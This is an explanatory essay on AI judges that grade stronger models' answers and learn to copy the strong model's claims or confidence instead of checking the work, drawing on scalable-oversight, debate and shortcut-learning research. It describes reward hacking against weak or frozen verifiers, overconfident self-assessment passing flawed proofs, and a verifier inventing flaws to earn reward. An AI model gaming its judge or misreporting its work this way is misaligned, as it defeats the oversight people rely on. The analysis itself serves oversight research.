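# Shortcut learning in AI judges that can read the strong model's own claims

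## What an AI judge reads and what it is trained to predict

An AI judge is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Developers use judges to grade work that ordinary programs can't grade, and to supply the reward when training other models. The judge is often the weaker of the two models, and it often reads the stronger model's claims about its own answer. Since the stronger model is usually right, a judge can score well by accepting those claims without examining the answer.

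Suppose a strong model is given an olympiad problem that asks for a proof. It writes two pages and ends by saying it is certain the proof is complete, but halfway down the second page it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A smaller model must then accept or reject the proof. It can check the proof line by line until it reaches the division, which is slow and may be beyond its ability, or it can rely on the strong model's stated certainty and accept.

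Misplaced certainty of this kind is common enough. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. (Their verifier was no weaker than the proof writer; the two grew out of the same base model.)

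The smaller model in the example is the judge, and its decision is the verdict. The strong model's claim is the answer it states, or its assertion that the answer is right. The strong model's stated confidence is how sure it says it is, in words or as a number. A judge copies when it gives the verdict that the claim implies, regardless of the evidence in the answer. It checks when it reaches a verdict from its own work on the question and the reasoning. A single correct verdict doesn't show which of these the judge did, because copying leads to a wrong verdict only in conflict cases, where the claim is wrong. The main concern in those cases is a false positive, where the judge accepts a wrong answer.

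### Why use a weaker judge, and why keep training it

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the usual sources, including formal checkers, learned reward models and judges that grade against a written rubric. A program can compare a number with the known answer or run code against tests, but it cannot grade a short story or the design of an experiment. For such tasks, developers rely on human experts, who are expensive and whose labels usually predate the model in training, or on ratings from another model, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) add in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that once models know more than any available person, whoever supervises them will be the weaker party. The hope is that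 such a supervisor can still judge answers, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one.

A separate judge also offers some independence. When one model both writes and grades, the grader shares the writer's blind spots. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a method for training models on their own verification, also has to guard against updates to the shared weights that can raise the reward simply by making the grader more permissive. A second model with its own weights avoids this. But if the judge copies the strong model's claims, its agreement looks like an independent check even though only the strong model has worked on the problem.

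The simplest arrangement is a frozen judge, whose weights stay fixed while the strong model trains. This can fail because the strong model's output keeps changing. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen even with a verifier that is accurate on the kind of reasoning it trained on. If the verifier rejects a step, the reasoner can keep replacing it until something passes. By then the reasoning may look nothing like the training examples, so the verifier's accuracy on those examples doesn't guarantee that its verdict is correct.

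There is some evidence that a weak or frozen judge does harm. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on medical questions against a weak verifier reached its best score on an outside benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Against a stronger verifier, the model was still improving at the last checkpoint. Because this compares a weak verifier with a stronger one, it doesn't show whether retraining the weak one would have helped. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) directly measured the decay of a frozen judge, though for image generators rather than text. The judge's rank correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator drifted. When they updated the judge on labels it had produced itself, agreement recovered briefly each time, but the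 peak of the recovery fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

So retraining the judge probably helps only if the labels come from outside the loop. Shao and colleagues did roughly this, retraining their verifier on newly labelled proofs as the proof writer improved. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) alternated between training a small verifier and training a larger "prover" that writes solutions, always on problems with known answers. However, each round of retraining gives the judge another chance to learn to rely on the strong model's claims, which are right more often than before if that model has improved.

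### The judge's input

What the judge sees varies a good deal between experiments. It can include:

- the question, with the answer options if there are any;
- the strong model's final answer;
- its visible reasoning;
- its stated confidence;
- a self-defence, in which it argues that its answer is right;
- a critic's remarks on the answer.

Elasky and colleagues arrange part of this list in levels, each giving the judge more to read. The judge first reads the problem and the proposed answer, then also the proposer's defence, and then also a critic's argument. "Visible" reasoning may not include everything the strong model wrote on the way to its answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) gave the arguing models a private space for thinking and showed the judge only the finished argument.

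A solution that ends in an answer asserts that answer, and its tone may be confident throughout, so deleting a phrase like "I am certain" does not remove the claim from the judge's input.

Two arrangements of this material recur in the literature, consultancy and debate. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer to a judge, who can often question the model before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge. In debate, a second model opposes or criticises the first before the judge decides. In classic debate, the two models defend opposite answers, but in Elasky and colleagues' version, one model proposes an answer and the critic is free to agree with it.

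Consultancy comes in two variants, which differ in how much a judge can gain by copying the consultant. Khan and colleagues made the consultant argue for the right answer in half of the runs and the wrong one in the other half, so a judge that always sided with it would score 50 percent. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, that answer was right on 88 percent of questions about an article, 84 percent of questions without one and 71 percent of questions with images. A judge could match those scores by always siding with the consultant, without reading its argument.

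### The label

Training compares the judge's verdict with a label that records whether the answer was correct. The verdict may be a choice between options, a yes or no, or a score. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had their judges choose between two statements and rate their own confidence from 0 to 100. This rating is separate from the confidence that the strong model states.

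The easiest labels to produce come from questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics. Their verifier reads a problem *x* and a solution *z* and returns a score *v*(*x*, *z*) between 0 and 1. A program labels the solution 1 if its final answer equals the known answer and 0 otherwise. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

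Proofs have no final answer to compare with a reference, so Shao and colleagues used expert scores. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs for them, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's, multiplied by a check that its output had the required format. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. It ran the verifier many times on each proof, used further model calls to check any flaw the verifier reported, and labelled the proof correct only if no flaw was confirmed.

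Either kind of label can be used to check the judge's verdict, but not how the judge reached it. Shao and colleagues had this problem with a verifier that could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws. They trained a second model to review the verifier's criticisms and added its rating to the reward. The second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed the improvement in the verifier's reasons.

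Developers have to train the judge on questions that people can grade, because only those have labels, even though they want to use it on questions that nobody can grade. The gradable questions will often be the easier ones, on which the strong model is most reliable.

### Shortcuts, from a horse to a language model

The best-known animal case of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse who performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners who did know it unknowingly tensed slightly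 as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped on that signal. As long as every questioner knew the answer, observers could not tell from his performances whether he was doing arithmetic or reading the questioner.

Machine learning has a close parallel in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the largest dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. A model has to sort these new sentences, called hypotheses, into the three classes, which should require reading the premise too. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier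 on the hypothesis alone. It got 67 percent right, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common class. The classifier could do this because the crowd workers' wording differed between classes. For example, they often added a negation to make a sentence false, so words like "nobody" and "never" helped predict that class. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same weakness. Their hypothesis-only classifier beat the most-common-class guess on six of ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypotheses written by language models also contain such clues to their class.

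Full systems read both sentences, so they may not work the same way as a classifier that succeeds by reading only one. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the items into those their classifier had solved and those it had not. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. The drop is large, but 72.7 percent is still far above chance, so the system had learned part of the real task along with the giveaways. We should expect trained judges to rely on both as well.

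*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supplied the standard definition of a shortcut. It is a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails when the data change in some systematic way that the intended rule would have handled. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network learns to use position instead of shape. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout doesn't reveal this, but when the shapes are moved, it can only guess.

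Balcan and colleagues prove that if a finite set *H* of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one, then (1/ε)(log |*H*| + log(1/δ)) labelled examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a verifier that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source. A verifier that accepts everything meets this guarantee if the strong model is wrong in less than a fraction ε of those cases.

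Copying differs from relying on the corners or the negations because a capable model's claim is evidence about whether its answer is right, whereas a star's position is no evidence about what a star is. Copying is still a shortcut because the judge's job is to catch the strong model's errors, and on those errors the claim is always misleading. A judge that deferred to the model might satisfy someone who only wanted good answers. The systematic change in the data is also easy to foresee here, since training the strong model for the judge's approval changes the data the judge sees.

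### Copying an option and accepting by default

The shortcut looks different depending on the form of the verdict. When a question has several options, the judge has to choose one, and it can copy the strong model's choice. The copied verdicts vary from question to question, so a log of them would look like the work of a judge that had assessed each question.

When a judge grades a single answer, the claim it reads is almost always that the answer is right, because a strong model seldom submits an answer that it calls wrong. A claim that rarely varies does little to separate good answers from bad, so a judge that copies it accepts nearly every answer, and could do the same without reading the claim. The classifier of Poliak and colleagues similarly gave every item the most common label on the four datasets where it had no usable giveaways. Elasky and colleagues score their judges by macro-F1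 instead of plain accuracy, because accuracy rewards a judge that defaults to one verdict. Macro-F1 rates performance on the correct and incorrect answers separately and averages the two.

Stated confidence adds a cue that does vary between answers. If the strong model gives 95 percent confidence for some answers and 60 percent for others, the judge can accept the answers above a threshold and reject the rest. If the stated confidence is at all informative, many of the rejected answers will be wrong, so this judge will look much more like a working judge than one that accepts everything would. It would still accept the proof with the division by zero, because the strong model expressed certainty about it.

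The forms also give different results under the obvious test, which is to remove the claim from the input. If a judge chooses among options by copying the claim, its accuracy should fall toward what it can achieve without it, while a judge that accepts by default behaves exactly as before.

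## When the strong model's claim is the best predictor of the correct verdict

Whether copying the strong model's claim beats checking the answer depends on how reliable the claim and the check are. Suppose a judge answers questions with two options, A and B, each equally likely to be right. The strong model claims one of them and is right on 90 percent of the questions. The judge can also work on the question itself, and this check picks the right option 70 percent of the time. In this example, the errors are independent given the truth, so the check fails equally often whether the claim is right or wrong.

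In 100 such questions, the claim and the check are both right on 63 and both wrong on 3. Only the claim is right on 27, and only the check is right on 7.

Suppose the strong model claims A and the check also points to A. Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is right:

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 95 percent.

If the check points to B instead, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79 percent in favour of A. So a judge that does the check and reasons perfectly about the result gives the verdict A both times. The check changes only its confidence, and its verdicts are identical to those of a judge that copied the claim without looking at the question.

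If the judge sided with its own check whenever that check disagreed with the strong model's claim, it would get 7 of the 10 conflict cases right. But it would also get 27 verdicts wrong that copying the claim would have got right, so its accuracy would fall from 90 percent to 70.

### When a check should overturn the claim

If the claim has reliability *p*, the check has reliability *q*, and the options are equally likely beforehand, the claim puts the odds in favour of its answer at *p*/(1 − *p*). A check that disagrees divides those odds by *q*/(1 − *q*). Here *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 27 to 7, which still favours the claim. A check should overturn a claim only if *q* is greater than *p*, because only then do the odds drop below even.

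Even if their errors aren't independent, the claim is more likely to be right than the check when the two disagree. The questions that both get right count equally towards *p* and *q*, so the share that only the claim gets right always exceeds the share that only the check gets right by *p* − *q*, or 20 questions in every 100. The overlap between their errors does change how informative a disagreement is. If the check failed on every question that the claim gets wrong, the two would disagree on 20 questions in 100 and the claim would be right on all 20. Disagreement would then be a reason to trust the claim more. The errors of two language models trained on similar text may well tend towards this kind of overlap.

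However, *p* and *q* are averages, and what matters is how reliable the claim and the check are in the case at hand. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses two friends who split a restaurant bill. Beforehand, each regards the other as equally good at arithmetic. One works out a share of $28 for a modest dinner and the other gets $280. On Elga's account, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had beforehand, on the supposition that a disagreement of just this kind would arise. Most people would expect to be right if a friend's answer struck them as insane, so the first friend can keep his $28. (If he learns that the other friend finds $28 just as insane, and past disputes of that sort have gone either way, he loses this advantage.)

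The proof with the hidden division by zero, from the previous section, is a case of this kind, because once the judge has found the division, its check is far more than 70 percent reliable on that proof. Suppose the check is 98 percent reliable on a fifth of the questions and 63 percent reliable on the rest, which averages to 70, while the claim is 90 percent reliable on both groups. A judge that follows its check on that fifth and the claim on the rest scores about 92 percent, compared with 90 percent for always copying the claim, but it can do this only if it can tell which questions are in that fifth.

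Combining its own view with the strong model's claim is hard even for a judge with a good sense of its own confidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two or more agents who give calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the cases to which an agent gives probability *p*, a fraction *p* turn out positive. They prove that if a fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no is never less accurate than the worst agent, it must essentially always follow the same agent. Averaging the probabilities can therefore be less accurate than the worst agent, and so can siding with whoever is more confident. This is because an agent who says 95 percent can be right 95 percent of the time overall but much less often when the other agent disagrees.

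The theorem's one exception is that a rule may switch to another agent who is completely certain, because a calibrated agent is never wrong when it is certain. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. The theorem applies most directly to an untrained judge, which has only a prompt to guide how it weighs the claim. A judge trained on labelled answers can learn how its own errors correlate with the strong model's, and Peng and colleagues list this kind of joint data as one of the things that make it possible to combine agents' predictions successfully.

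### What the check is worth in training

How much a judge gains by checking depends on how training scores its answers. Under log loss, the judge gives a probability, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, measured in nats. A judge with no information gives 50 percent, for a loss of 0.69 nats per question. The check alone lowers the loss to 0.61, a gain of about 0.08 nats. The claim alone lowers it to 0.33, and the two together lower it to 0.29, so the check adds only about 0.03 nats when the judge already has the claim.

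If the judge is rewarded only for the right verdict, checking doesn't increase its reward, since it scores 90 percent with or without the check. If checking lowers the reward, for example through a penalty on long outputs, the judge does better by not checking. Asking for a score instead of a verdict doesn't necessarily help. Shao and colleagues' reward falls as the distance between score and label grows. When the labels are all 0 or 1, a judge maximises this reward by always giving the more probable label as its score, so it again gets no extra reward for distinguishing 79 percent from 95 percent.

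These figures describe the best rule a judge could learn. How fast training finds it is a separate matter.

### Grading single answers, and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic applies when the judge grades one answer at a time and 90 percent of the answers are correct, with the base rate in place of the claim. When the check reports an error, the probability that the answer is correct falls from 90 percent to 79 percent, so a judge that maximizes accuracy still accepts it. A judge that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate, but its false positive rate is 100 percent because it accepts every wrong answer. A judge that follows its check is 70 percent accurate, with a false positive rate of 30 percent. Comparing the two on accuracy would therefore favor the judge that accepts everything, even though it can't catch errors.

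In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend a metric that avoids this. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge that accepts everything scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, and the judge that follows its check scores 70 percent.

The argument uses a related quantity, Youden's *J*, which is the acceptance rate on correct answers minus the acceptance rate on wrong ones. When the share of a strong model's answers that are correct rises, the share that the judge accepts rises by *J* times as much. For the judge that follows its check, *J* is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a rise from 80 to 90 percent correct lifts the acceptance rate from 62 to 66 percent. For the judge that accepts everything, *J* is zero, so its acceptance rate is the same for a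 good model and a bad one. Balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1)/2, so the two measures rank judges in the same order.

In one of their comparisons, which has proportions close to the example's, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. The first caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and higher macro-F1 (0.71 to 0.68), the metric Elasky and colleagues use, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). In the 90/70 example, the checking judge still has a higher macro-F1 than the accept-everything judge (0.56 to 0.47).

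Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error unequally, though. With 83 violations and 917 harmless responses, it gives one violation as much weight as eleven harmless responses. In the 90/70 example, a wrong answer counts nine times as much as a correct one. After a failed check, the odds are 27 to 7 that the answer is correct, so a judge should reject it if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.9 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Nine is well above that threshold, so the best policy under balanced accuracy is to follow the check, even though that policy loses under plain accuracy.

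The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is another common choice. With TP and FP for the correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and correct answers that it rejects, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. For a judge that accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. The checking judge gets 0.25 when 90 percent of answers are correct and 0.40 when half are, so unlike balanced accuracy, the MCC still depends on the mix of answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* because it uses all four counts and an uneven mix affects it less than accuracy. When they trained a strong model against a weaker frozen judge with no critic, the judge's MCC fell while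 the reward rose, so the reward alone would have made the training look successful.

Neither metric exposes the copying judge on the two-option questions. The right option is A half the time and B half the time, and Collot and colleagues note that balanced accuracy equals accuracy when labels are balanced. The copying judge scores 90 percent on both and has an MCC of 0.8, against 0.4 for the checking judge. To catch it, a developer has to split the questions by whether the claim was right. The copying judge gets 100 percent where the claim was right and zero where it was wrong, while the checking judge gets 70 percent on each group.

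### Adding the strong model's stated confidence

A judge that sees only the strong model's bare claims has to treat them all as equally reliable. If the model also states a calibrated confidence, the judge can separate the claims that are nearly always right from the less reliable ones. Suppose the model states 96 percent confidence on 500 of 600 questions and 60 percent on the other 100. If it is calibrated, it is right on 480 of the first group and 60 of the second, which is still 90 percent overall.

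The number adds about 0.07 nats to the bare claim, more than twice what the check added. It also makes the check useful. On the 100 shaky questions, the check is right 70 percent of the time, more often than the claim, so the judge should follow the check there. That raises the judge's accuracy from 90 percent to just under 92. The gain depends on the check staying at 70 percent on those questions, and it may not, since questions that are hard for the strong model will often be hard for the weaker one too. If the check drops below 60 percent on them, copying the claim on every question is again the best policy.

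Now suppose the strong model is overconfident and states 99 percent where it is right 96 percent of the time, and 90 percent where it is right 60 percent of the time. A judge that takes these numbers at face value never overturns a claim, because even a stated 90 percent outweighs its own check. Its log loss goes back up to 0.33 nats, which erases the benefit of having the number. A judge trained on labels could do better by learning that this model is right only 60 percent of the time when it states 90 percent. That works only while the strong model keeps using the numbers in the same way, and training it for the judge's approval can reward it for changing how it uses them. If it states 99 percent for everything, the number adds no information to the bare claim.

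Stated confidence also makes copying harder to detect with the metrics above. For example, the threshold judge from the previous section could grade single answers from the calibrated model, accepting those stated with 96 percent confidence and rejecting those stated with 60 percent.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
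| Follows its own check | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Accepts at 96%, rejects at 60% | 87% | 33% | 78% | 0.45 |

The judge that reads only the strong model's confidence beats the checking judge on three of the four measures and nearly matches it on the fourth. A judge that accepts by default scores poorly on balanced accuracy and the MCC, but one that copies the strong model's confidence scores well on both when that confidence predicts correctness. All of the confidence-reading judge's false positives are wrong answers that the strong model was sure of, which are the errors a developer most needs a judge to catch.

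### When the labels repeat the strong model's errors

So far the labels have been perfect, which is also what Balcan and colleagues assume when they prove that a verifier can learn from labelled examples. In practice the labels may come from a model related to the strong one, or from people whom the same plausible mistake deceives. Suppose that for eight of every ten questions the strong model gets wrong, the label is wrong in the same way. (The figure is only for illustration.)

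If the strong model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and the labels mark 8 of those wrong answers as correct, a judge that copies every claim will agree with the labels on 98 questions. A judge that always gives the true answer will agree on only 92. Training on these labels would therefore push a judge towards copying, even if it could solve every question itself. Its score would also rise on a test set labelled in the same way, so the change would look like an improvement.

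If a fraction *p* of the strong model's claims are correct and the labels repeat a fraction *c* of its errors, the copying judge scores *p* + (1 − *p*)*c* and the perfect judge scores 1 − (1 − *p*)*c*. The scores are equal at *c* = ½, and above that the copying judge scores higher. A more reliable strong model narrows the gap but doesn't change which judge scores higher.

Balanced accuracy still helps when the judge grades single answers. On these labels, a judge that accepts everything scores 50 percent and a perfect judge scores 96 percent. But the labels mark only two answers in every hundred as wrong, and the perfect judge's score depends on those two, so a small test set would give a poor estimate of it. Balanced accuracy doesn't help with two-option questions, where the judge that accepts everything still scores 98 percent and the perfect judge 92 percent.

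Labels of this kind also make the strong model look 98 percent reliable when it is 90 percent reliable. Elga discusses a similar fault in reasoning, known as bootstrapping, in which someone decides that his colour vision is reliable because the walls that look red to him are red, judging by his own eyesight. More data from the same source wouldn't help him or the judge.

### The case for deferring, and what it leaves out

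Philosophers who write about expertise might say that the copying judge is being rational. Elga gives the example of deferring to a weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, so does he, because he defers both to her information and to her judgment of it. *Deference done better* treats deferring to an expert as preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) credits Dorst and colleagues with a formal result behind this, which is that you trust a source exactly when you expect it to be at least as accurate as you are. Trusting a source on some quantity here means that whenever you learn its estimate is at least a certain value, yours is too. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time should expect a model that is right 90 percent of the time to be at least as accurate as itself.

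*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the strongest version of this view, on which the output of a reliable AI system should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. Its main support is the track-record argument that any compromise with a source that reliably outperforms you risks lowering your accuracy. Compromise does lower accuracy in the example, where a judge that sided with its check in a random half of the disagreements would score 80 percent.

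Lange nevertheless rejects the view. An AI system with an impressive record may seem infallible, and its users may assume that its output already accounts for whatever they know. He argues that users should treat the output as one reason among others. In his version, users defer by default unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't account for.

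This is more sensible, but it doesn't change the verdict in the 90/70 example. The judge that worked through Bayes' rule counted the claim as one reason among others and still sided with it every time. Lange's conditions would help with the division by zero, which the strong model plausibly overlooked, and with questions unlike any the strong model has been tested on. In other cases, the judge should still defer under those conditions.

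The better reply is that the argument for deference applies to someone who can ask only one source whether A or B is right. That person should ask the strong model. A developer who uses a judge already has the strong model's answer and wants to know whether to believe it. A copied verdict gives the developer no further information, because it can be predicted from the claim. The verdict of the 70 percent check provides the 0.03 nats calculated above, so the less accurate judge is more useful to the developer.

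The 0.03-nat difference matters more in practice than its size suggests. Suppose the strong model produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The checking judge rejects 340, of which 70 are wrong, and accepts 660, of which 30 are wrong. A developer who sends only the rejected answers to human experts finds 70 percent of the errors while paying them to read about a third of the answers. The copying judge rejects nothing, so the developer would have to pick answers for review at random, and reviewing 340 of them would find about 34 errors.

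Balcan and colleagues build this purpose into a second, stricter definition of a good verifier. It requires that on most problems the verifier accept no faulty reasoning while accepting at least some correct solutions, whereas the weaker definition requires a low error rate on typical reasoning. A judge that accepts everything fails the stricter standard on every problem that has a faulty solution, however good the strong model is on average. The stricter standard can also require much more data. If a problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees them all, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers, as it does under the weaker standard. If a problem may have many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers.

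The 90 percent figure also may not hold on questions that nobody can grade, because it was measured on questions that people could. Suppose the strong model is right only 60 percent of the time on the ungradable questions. If the check remains 70 percent reliable there, the checking judge's rejection rate rises from 34 percent to 46 percent, which warns the developer without any new labels. The copying judge's rejection rate stays at zero, so it gives no warning.

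## How training settles on the claim instead of on checking

In the 90/70 example, a judge that combines its own check with the claim has a log loss about 0.03 nats lower than a judge that only reads the claim, so the best rule uses both. But training by gradient descent changes the judge's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and relying on the claim usually lowers the loss sooner than checking does. This leaves less error for the check to correct.

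### Predictivity and availability

How much a network relies on a feature depends on the feature's predictivity and availability, which *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats separately. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. In the example, the claim has a predictivity of 90 percent and the check 70 percent. The claim is also far more available, because it is written in the judge's input, often on the last line, while the judge has to produce the check by working on the question.

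Hermann and colleagues generated data with two hidden features. The "core" feature agreed with the label 90 percent of the time, and the "shortcut" agreed at most that often. They mixed both into inputs of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by amplifying its part of the mixture. They measured how much more each trained network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the two features were equally predictive, networks favored the amplified one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased this way, while networks without nonlinear units showed little bias.

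They also proved a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, using a simplified formula for the network and assuming tightly clustered data. Such a network always favours the more available of two equally predictive features if its units are ReLUs, the most common nonlinear unit, but availability makes no difference to what it relies on if its units are linear.

The shortcuts in these experiments were no more predictive than the alternative features, so only their availability favored them. The strong model's claim is both more available and more predictive. This makes heavy reliance on it more likely, but also partly justified, since even the best classifier would rely mostly on the claim. Only the reliance beyond that level is a fault of training.

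### A judge with two features

Logistic regression, the simplest trainable classifier, is enough to show the effect. Let the label, the claim *c* and the check *k* each be +1 or −1, for options A and B, with the same reliabilities as before. To represent the cost of computing the check, the judge receives it at a fifth of its size. Its score is

*f* = *w*₁*c* + 0.2 *w*₂*k*,

and it gives option A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). Both weights start at zero, so at first the judge gives every option 50 percent.

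Under log loss, the gradient on a weight (here, how fast the loss falls as the weight grows) is an average over questions. Each question contributes the probability that the judge gives to the wrong option, multiplied by the size of the feature. The contribution counts as positive if the feature points to the right option and negative if it points to the wrong one. At the start, this gives

- for the claim: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4;
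- for the check: 0.5 × 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04.

The tenfold gap comes from a factor of five for availability and a factor of two for predictivity. The score multiplies the check's weight by another 0.2, so the check's contribution to the score grows one-fiftieth as fast as the claim's.

Now suppose training has fitted the judge's weight on the claim but barely changed its weight on the check. The claim's weight is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the judge gives the claimed option a probability of 90 percent. It gives the wrong option 10 percent when the claim is right and 90 percent in conflict cases, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The gradient on the check is therefore 0.18 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0144, or 36 percent of its initial value, even though the check is as reliable as before.

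Since the gradient isn't zero, a linear model learns the check if it trains for long enough. With a learning rate of 1 and the whole dataset in every step, the claim's weight gets 90 percent of the way to its final value in about 20 steps, and the check's weight takes about 670. After training, the check moves the score by ln(7/3), or about 0.85, and the claim moves it by 2.2, so the verdict still follows the claim every time, as it has since the first step. Accuracy therefore stays at 90 percent throughout, and a developer who stopped training when accuracy levelled off would stop long before the judge had learned the check.

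Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can make the delay permanent. With a coefficient of 0.01, the claim keeps 88 percent of the weight it would have without the penalty, while the check keeps only 26 percent. The check would keep 48 percent if the judge couldn't see the claim, so the claim's presence removes nearly half of the check's influence.

The toy model leaves out a good deal, so it understates the claim's advantage over checking in some ways and overstates it in others. A real judge has to build its check from many weights, whereas the toy model starts with a finished one. Until those weights work together, the check may be no better than a guess, in which case there is no gradient to strengthen it. But developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient of each weight separately. In the toy model, this would shrink the initial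 gap in influence from about fifty-fold to about five-fold.

The toy check is also equally reliable on every question. If it were nearly certain to be right on some, as with the division by zero, stopping training too soon would make the judge less accurate as well.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Nonlinear networks may never learn the harder feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simple if a boundary made of only a few straight pieces can separate the classes using it. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten zero above a small photo of a car for one class, and a handwritten one above a small photo of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks learned to sort these images perfectly using only the digit. Randomly swapping the photos did not change their predictions, even though one of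 the four, when trained on the photos alone, could tell cars from trucks 95.4 percent of the time.

The digit was always right, so using it did not lower the networks' accuracy on the original data. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95 percent predictive and added complex features that were 100 percent predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95 percent accuracy on new data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100 percent. This failure is worse than the toy judge's because the neglected features would have improved the verdicts.

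Their theorem covers a narrower case, a network with one hidden layer trained on artificial data in which a simple feature and a more complex one both predict the label perfectly. After a few steps of training, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the complex one, where *d* is the number of inputs. The proof uses hinge loss, which stops producing a gradient once the network classifies an example correctly by a set margin. If the strong model's claim is wrong on one question in ten, a judge that relies on it still makes errors that training can correct, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly to a judge. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) add in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial datasets because there is no general definition of a feature.

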